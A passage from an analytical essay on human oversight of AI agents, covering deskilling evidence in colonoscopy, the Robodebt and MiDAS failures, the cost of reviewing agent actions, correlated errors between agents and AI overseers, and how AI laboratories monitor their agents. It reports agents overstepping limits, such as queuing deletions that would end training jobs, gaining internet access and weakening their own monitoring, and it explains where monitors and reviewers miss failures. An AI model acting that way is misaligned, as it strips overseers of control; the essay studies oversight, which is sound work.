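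Using AI may not have made the doctors worse at finding adenomas. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37 per cent of the patients had come. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. That difference could be chance. If it wasn't, either the doctors had become less attentive in general or the new patients had fewer adenomas to find. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as they would if their early results had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

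Doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are also unlikely to forget in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause. If the doctors were only looking less carefully, their performance should recover once they know that the AI will not return.

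Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested roughly that in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was gone. The measure was the share of patients in whom they found a growth of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
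|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect seen in Poland may fade once doctors stop using it.

The Norwegian study does not rule out a drop among experienced doctors nearly as large as the Polish one. The confidence interval for their odds ratio extends down to 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. These doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. In that case, the result doesn't show whether relying on AI would weaken their skills.

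Other research doesn't resolve the question. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection rates without AI didn't decline after AI arrived, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on their study, calls the results reassuring. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that the study ran for three years, long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

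All of these doctors had learned the work before they used AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry more about people who never learn it, because firms see no point in training them. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five trials and finds that AI helps beginners while they are using it. It names the effect on their later unaided performance as the priority for future research. If a hospital lost its AI system next month, its doctors could probably work without it. Nobody knows whether that will still be true in 20 years, when most of its doctors may have trained with AI.

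### Why some errors lasted for years

Skill was not what delayed the corrections in Australia and Michigan. Both agencies could find people to do the work, and the delay came from the route between a wrong decision and somebody with the power to stop the system:

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Wimbledon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could see the error | The claimant, if a notice arrived | The accused, if a notice arrived | Players, umpire and spectators |
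| Who could act on it | A tribunal, one case at a time | An appeal body, one case at a time | The umpire, at once |
| Time until the system changed | 3 years 2 months | 22 months | 1 day |
| Reach of the error | About 433,000 people | About 20,000 people | One game |

Detecting an error quickly helps only if the person who finds it can stop it, or if someone who can stop it wants to know. Robodebt's errors were public knowledge nationwide by January 2017, when the system had used averaging against about 100,000 people. The royal commission's overview on barnoldlaw argues that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Abandoning it would have spared as many as 330,000 others.

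Individual appeals are a weak defence against an error in the rule itself. An appeal fully corrects a caseworker's misreading of one payslip, but if a program misreads every uneven income, an appeal corrects only one case, and everyone who doesn't appeal still has a false debt. An agency that treats each successful appeal as an isolated exception can keep losing them for years. It would do better to check, after each one, how many other people the same rule had affected. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended something close to this when it asked the agency to bring tribunal rulings with wider legal significance to the attention of senior officials.

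The tennis system could also repeat an error, as it did when it missed three calls in one game. But a player who thinks a call is wrong says so within seconds, while everyone can still see the evidence, and both players want a system they can trust in the next match. A person accused of fraud over a claim from 2007 may no longer have the payslips, and the agency gains money if they give up. Removing human approval is therefore easier to justify where mistakes are obvious and somebody independent can halt the process. That describes many coding tasks better than it describes benefits decisions, although a coding agent that quietly leaks data is closer to MiDAS because the mistake is hard to notice.

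So far, the cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions can correct a bad removal of oversight more than they support the fear that removal is permanent. But the corrections in Australia and Michigan depended on courts and journalists outside the agencies, and came too late for many of the people harmed. The evidence on skill is too short-term to support either view. Researchers could test whether doctors can still work well without AI by withdrawing it for a month from randomly chosen doctors who have used it for at least five years, including some who trained with it from the start. If the doctors who trained with AI found as many adenomas that month as older colleagues who had learned without it, hospitals could expect to restore human judgement when they needed it. If they found far fewer, hospitals would be losing that ability as the older doctors retired.

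## What to expect as agents become more capable

Robodebt produced so many false debts that newspapers noticed within months. More capable agents should fail less often, which makes oversight look less necessary and makes it harder to tell whether it is still needed. In this section, a prediction about such agents is "supported" if measurements already show the change, "plausible" if the evidence points to it but a step in the reasoning is missing, and "speculative" if it depends on events nobody has observed.

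### Why each check looks less worthwhile

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a year, and a developer reviews each one at a cost of $0.50, or $500,000 a year. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers catch 13.6 per cent of those, as Anthropic's testers did, they stop 136 harmful actions a year at about $3,700 each. If the company switches to a better agent that takes one harmful action in 100,000, the same reviewers stop between one and two a year, at about $370,000 each. The reviews then save money only if the average harmful action would cost more than that. If the company also had an automated check as good as auto mode, the reviewers would stop one more harmful action about every 18 years, at a cost of $8.8 million.

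The automated check loses value too, but it may be cheap enough to keep. If it costs one cent per action and stops 89 per cent of the harmful ones, the company pays about $1,100 for each harmful action stopped. As agents improve, companies are therefore likely to drop routine human approval long before they drop automated review. Most Claude Code users had already weakened or bypassed their approval prompts by June 2026, which supports this prediction, although fatigue probably explains more of that than any calculation.

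The calculation assumes that each harmful action does as much damage as before, but companies tend to give better agents larger tasks and wider access. If harmful actions become 100 times rarer but 100 times more damaging, a review is worth the same as before. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands. A company that gives an agent that much access has good reason to have a person review the few actions that could do such damage, and many plausibly will.

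Companies can also underestimate the risk of removing checks by judging each one separately. Suppose two automated checks each stop 90 per cent of harmful actions, and their misses are independent. Of ten harmful actions a year, the two together let through 0.1 on average. Removing either check lets through 0.9 more, which may look acceptable. But removing both lets through 9.9 more, over five times the sum of the two separate estimates.

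### What a good record leaves open

When harm is rare, whether review is worthwhile depends on a few large losses, and a good record contains little information about those. By the "rule of three" used earlier, 1,000 tasks without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If each task gets one review that costs $0.50 and catches failures at the testers' rate, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent makes review worthwhile when a failure would lose the company more than about $1,200. At one failure in 100,000, the threshold is $370,000. The company can't tell from 1,000 clean tasks which rate applies. To rule out rates above one in 100,000, it would need 300,000 clean tasks. That would take 300 days at 1,000 a day, and by then the vendor would probably have replaced the model.

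The same arithmetic applies to safety tests that find no failures. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could hijack its agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. By the rule of three, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent. But the 720 attempts consisted of 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. If repetitions of a scenario usually turn out the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 4 per cent.

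A record can also flatter the agent because it includes other people's corrections. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this "masking" and gives a simple formula:

delivered accuracy = agent's accuracy + (1 − agent's accuracy) × share of errors corrected

If an agent is right 67 per cent of the time and a reviewer corrects 70 per cent of its errors, about 90 per cent of the finished work is right. A manager who sees only the finished work might decide that the agent no longer needs the reviewer, and accuracy would then fall to 67 per cent. A diligent reviewer's corrections could also hide a decline in the agent's work for months. Azevedo's results come from theory and simulation, but a company should still record what the agent produces before anyone corrects it, and base its trust in the agent on that record.

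### Why checks may loosen, return and loosen again

Even a careful principal could go through a cycle of removing and restoring checks. Suppose a principal expects one harmful action in 1,000, and holds that expectation as firmly as if it came from 1,000 observed actions. A harmful action costs $10,000 and always comes to light. Reviews cost $0.50 and catch 13.6 per cent, so they pay while the expected rate is above one in 2,720. With the updating formula that Biswas and colleagues use, the principal behaves as follows:

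| Point in the agent's work | Expected rate of harm | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 in 1,000 | Reviews every action |
| After 1,720 harmless actions | 1 in 2,720 | Stops reviewing |
| First harmful action, at number 4,000 | 1 in 2,500 | Starts again |
| After 440 more harmless actions | 1 in 2,720 | Stops again |

Nobody in this example panics or grows careless. The second period of review is much shorter than the first. If the first harmful action had been the 10,000th action, the expected rate of harmful actions would have risen only to one in 5,500, and the principal would not have restored the reviews. Better agents should therefore produce longer periods without incident, after which an ordinary incident has less effect on how people supervise them. A shocking incident could have more effect, because it changes how much harm the principal expects a failure to do.

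OpenAI has gone through part of this cycle. In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that the company should aim to trust agents with the same permissions as employees, perhaps as soon as late 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI instead tightened its controls after the July breach. As of late 2026, OpenAI still generally requires staff who use its coding agent to have an automated reviewer.

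There is no evidence yet for the step from tightening back to loosening, because OpenAI has not been through a long quiet period since the breach. The cycle is therefore a plausible inference from how individuals and one company have behaved. It should be weakest for automated controls that cost little and interrupt nobody, and strongest for human approval, which people notice every time they use it.

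### What could make the loss permanent

A cycle does limited damage if people can always restore the checks, but one threat to that ability is the loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues build on a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, known as the "irony of automation". The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared for the rare emergencies when they are needed. Better agents make this worse by failing less often. Mitchell and colleagues also describe experienced developers who rely too much on an agent when they work in an unfamiliar programming language, so even an expert can be a poor overseer of a particular task. The evidence from medicine doesn't show that skilled people lose their ability quickly, and the danger is greater for people who never acquire the skill.

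The volume of agents' actions also threatens human oversight. OpenAI has set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is famous in mathematics. If each agent took one action a minute and a person spent 30 seconds reviewing each action, OpenAI would need 5,000 people reviewing at any moment, which would be impractical even after an incident.

Reviewers don't have to see everything, though. Azevedo derives the smallest share of an agent's work that they must cover to reach a target:

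share to review = (target − agent's accuracy) ÷ ((1 − agent's accuracy) × share of errors corrected)

Suppose 80 per cent of finished work must be correct, and reviewers correct 65 per cent of the errors in whatever they review. They must review 85 per cent of an agent's work if it is right 55 per cent of the time, but only 14 per cent if it is right 78 per cent of the time. The same reviewers could therefore keep up with about six times as much work from the better agent. They may be unable to keep up if agents' output grows faster than their improving accuracy reduces the share that needs review, or if the target is so strict that almost everything needs review.

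Competition may also keep a company from restoring its checks. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Its proposal would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass agreed limits. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the threshold. OpenAI also says it will work with other leading laboratories on voluntary standards even without government support, and will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. OpenAI has an interest in asking its rivals to accept the limits it is considering for itself, but its own pauses show that it is sometimes willing to slow down alone.

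If all of these conditions held across many industries, the outcome would resemble the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. That remains speculative. Nobody has documented an organisation that tried to restore human review of its agents and couldn't.

### When AI systems oversee AI systems

Handing the review to another AI system solves the problems of volume and fatigue. The AI reviewer can read every action, and while the testers' catch rate fell in long sessions, auto mode's did not. An AI reviewer can also improve along with the agents. In OpenAI's tests, Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and working out what the user wanted. Their reviewer refused the agent's action in 90.3 per cent of constructed cases in which the agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible.

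The arrangement is much less useful if the overseer and the agent make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are unrelated), then:

share both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

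Suppose an agent and its overseer each mistake 10 per cent of harmful actions for safe ones. Both would misjudge 1 per cent of harmful actions if their errors were unrelated, but about 4.2 per cent if their errors had a correlation of 0.36.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families and found that using an overseer from a different developer helps less than people assume. When they read each model's verdict from its internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. The formula helps to explain why. In the example above, cutting the correlation to 0.26 would reduce the shared misses from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent, while halving the overseer's own error rate would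 reduce them to 2.9 per cent. A principal should therefore give more weight to an overseer's accuracy than to who developed it.

Other studies also find a large overlap in AI systems' errors. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two AI agents sorted 82,332 cases by urgency. Each was wrong about 19 or 20 per cent of the time, and both were wrong in 13.4 per cent of cases, compared with the 3.8 per cent expected if their errors were unrelated. A cautious rule dealt with many of their disagreements, which is probably part of why the two agreed in 90.6 per cent of the dangerous underestimates that remained. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors that older models from three companies made on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Adding more overseers may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading AI judges together provide about as much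 independent information as two.

These models all judged the same fixed questions, but an overseer can have information that the agent lacks or ignores. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer that isn't told what a program should do can only check the code against itself. Giving the reviewer the user's original request, or the results of tests that the agent did not write, may therefore help more than switching to a reviewer from another company.

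Human reviewers don't necessarily catch what automated overseers miss. Anthropic's testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to expect human review to work even less well on AI-generated safety research. Agents trained on human judgements learn to avoid the errors that people notice, so their remaining errors will resemble those that people miss. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. A growing share of serious failures may therefore come from actions that the agent, the automated overseer and the human reviewer all considered safe.

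### How laboratories oversee their own agents

AI laboratories have the most capable agents and use them to write code and do research, so their practices may show what other organisations will do later. At Anthropic, auto mode is the default for all internal use of Claude Code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that a model was already reviewing every proposed code change at OpenAI by late 2025. The reviewer and the code writer were versions of the same Codex model, so the concern about shared blind spots applies most strongly here. Developers reacted positively to more than 80 per cent of the model's reviews, but that figure doesn't account for errors that both the model and the developer missed.

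OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and release. The company relies on different protections at each stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm and because nobody individually checks the huge number of actions a model takes in training. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's own good behaviour and automated checks. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

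OpenAI monitors everything its most advanced models produce in research and internal use. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers of automated detection and investigation that come before any human response. People also set the rules and supervise the system as a whole, through an internal safety group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In the terms used earlier, they are on the loop for alerts and over the loop for everything else. This supports the prediction that AI systems will do most of the reviewing of other AI systems, at least in AI laboratories.

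In the September incident, monitoring detected the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. An agent that acts once a second could take 9,000 actions in that time. OpenAI has since built a system under which such an agent could take about 35 actions after a decision to stop it. The faster shutdown doesn't shorten the time people need to decide, although some halts are now automatic.

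All of this depends on the monitoring continuing to work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring. A period without alerts is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it appears, and laboratories need to test their monitors as well as their agents. OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of internal activity. It also assesses how easy each model is to monitor, since cheating is easier to catch when the model has written down its intention to cheat.

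### Signs that would confirm or refute the predictions

| Prediction | Standing | Sign that it is right | Sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stop approving routine actions | Supported | Manual approval keeps losing share in vendors' usage figures | Many users return to it without an incident or a law to make them |
| People keep approving rare, costly actions | Plausible | Companies reserve these for people, who catch planted errors | People approve these without reading them too |
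| AI systems do most of the reviewing of AI | Supported | Human reviewers see a shrinking share of agents' actions | Laboratories bring back human approval for ordinary actions |
| Checks loosen, return and loosen again | Plausible | A laboratory drops a barrier after a quiet period, with no new test results | The barriers built in 2026 survive several quiet years |
| More of the serious failures get past agent and overseer alike | Plausible | Incident reports increasingly show that the AI reviewer approved the action | Reviewers usually raised the alarm and people responded too late |
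| The loss of human checks becomes permanent | Speculative | Organisations try to restore review and can't find competent people | Restored reviewers catch planted errors as well as their predecessors did |

Some warning signs should appear before any incident. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether reviewers spend less time on each decision while approving as much as ever, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise.

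So far the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will replace approval of each action with other forms of control, at least in laboratories that have recently had a serious scare. Kulveit and colleagues' more pessimistic view depends on whether those controls last. Laboratories could help to settle this by planting harmless violations at random and publishing each quarter how many their monitors caught, how long people took to respond and which controls the company had relaxed. If the results held steady through two years without a major incident, the fear that quiet periods erode oversight would look exaggerated. If the results worsened, the laboratories would be losing control even if their agents' ordinary performance was improving.
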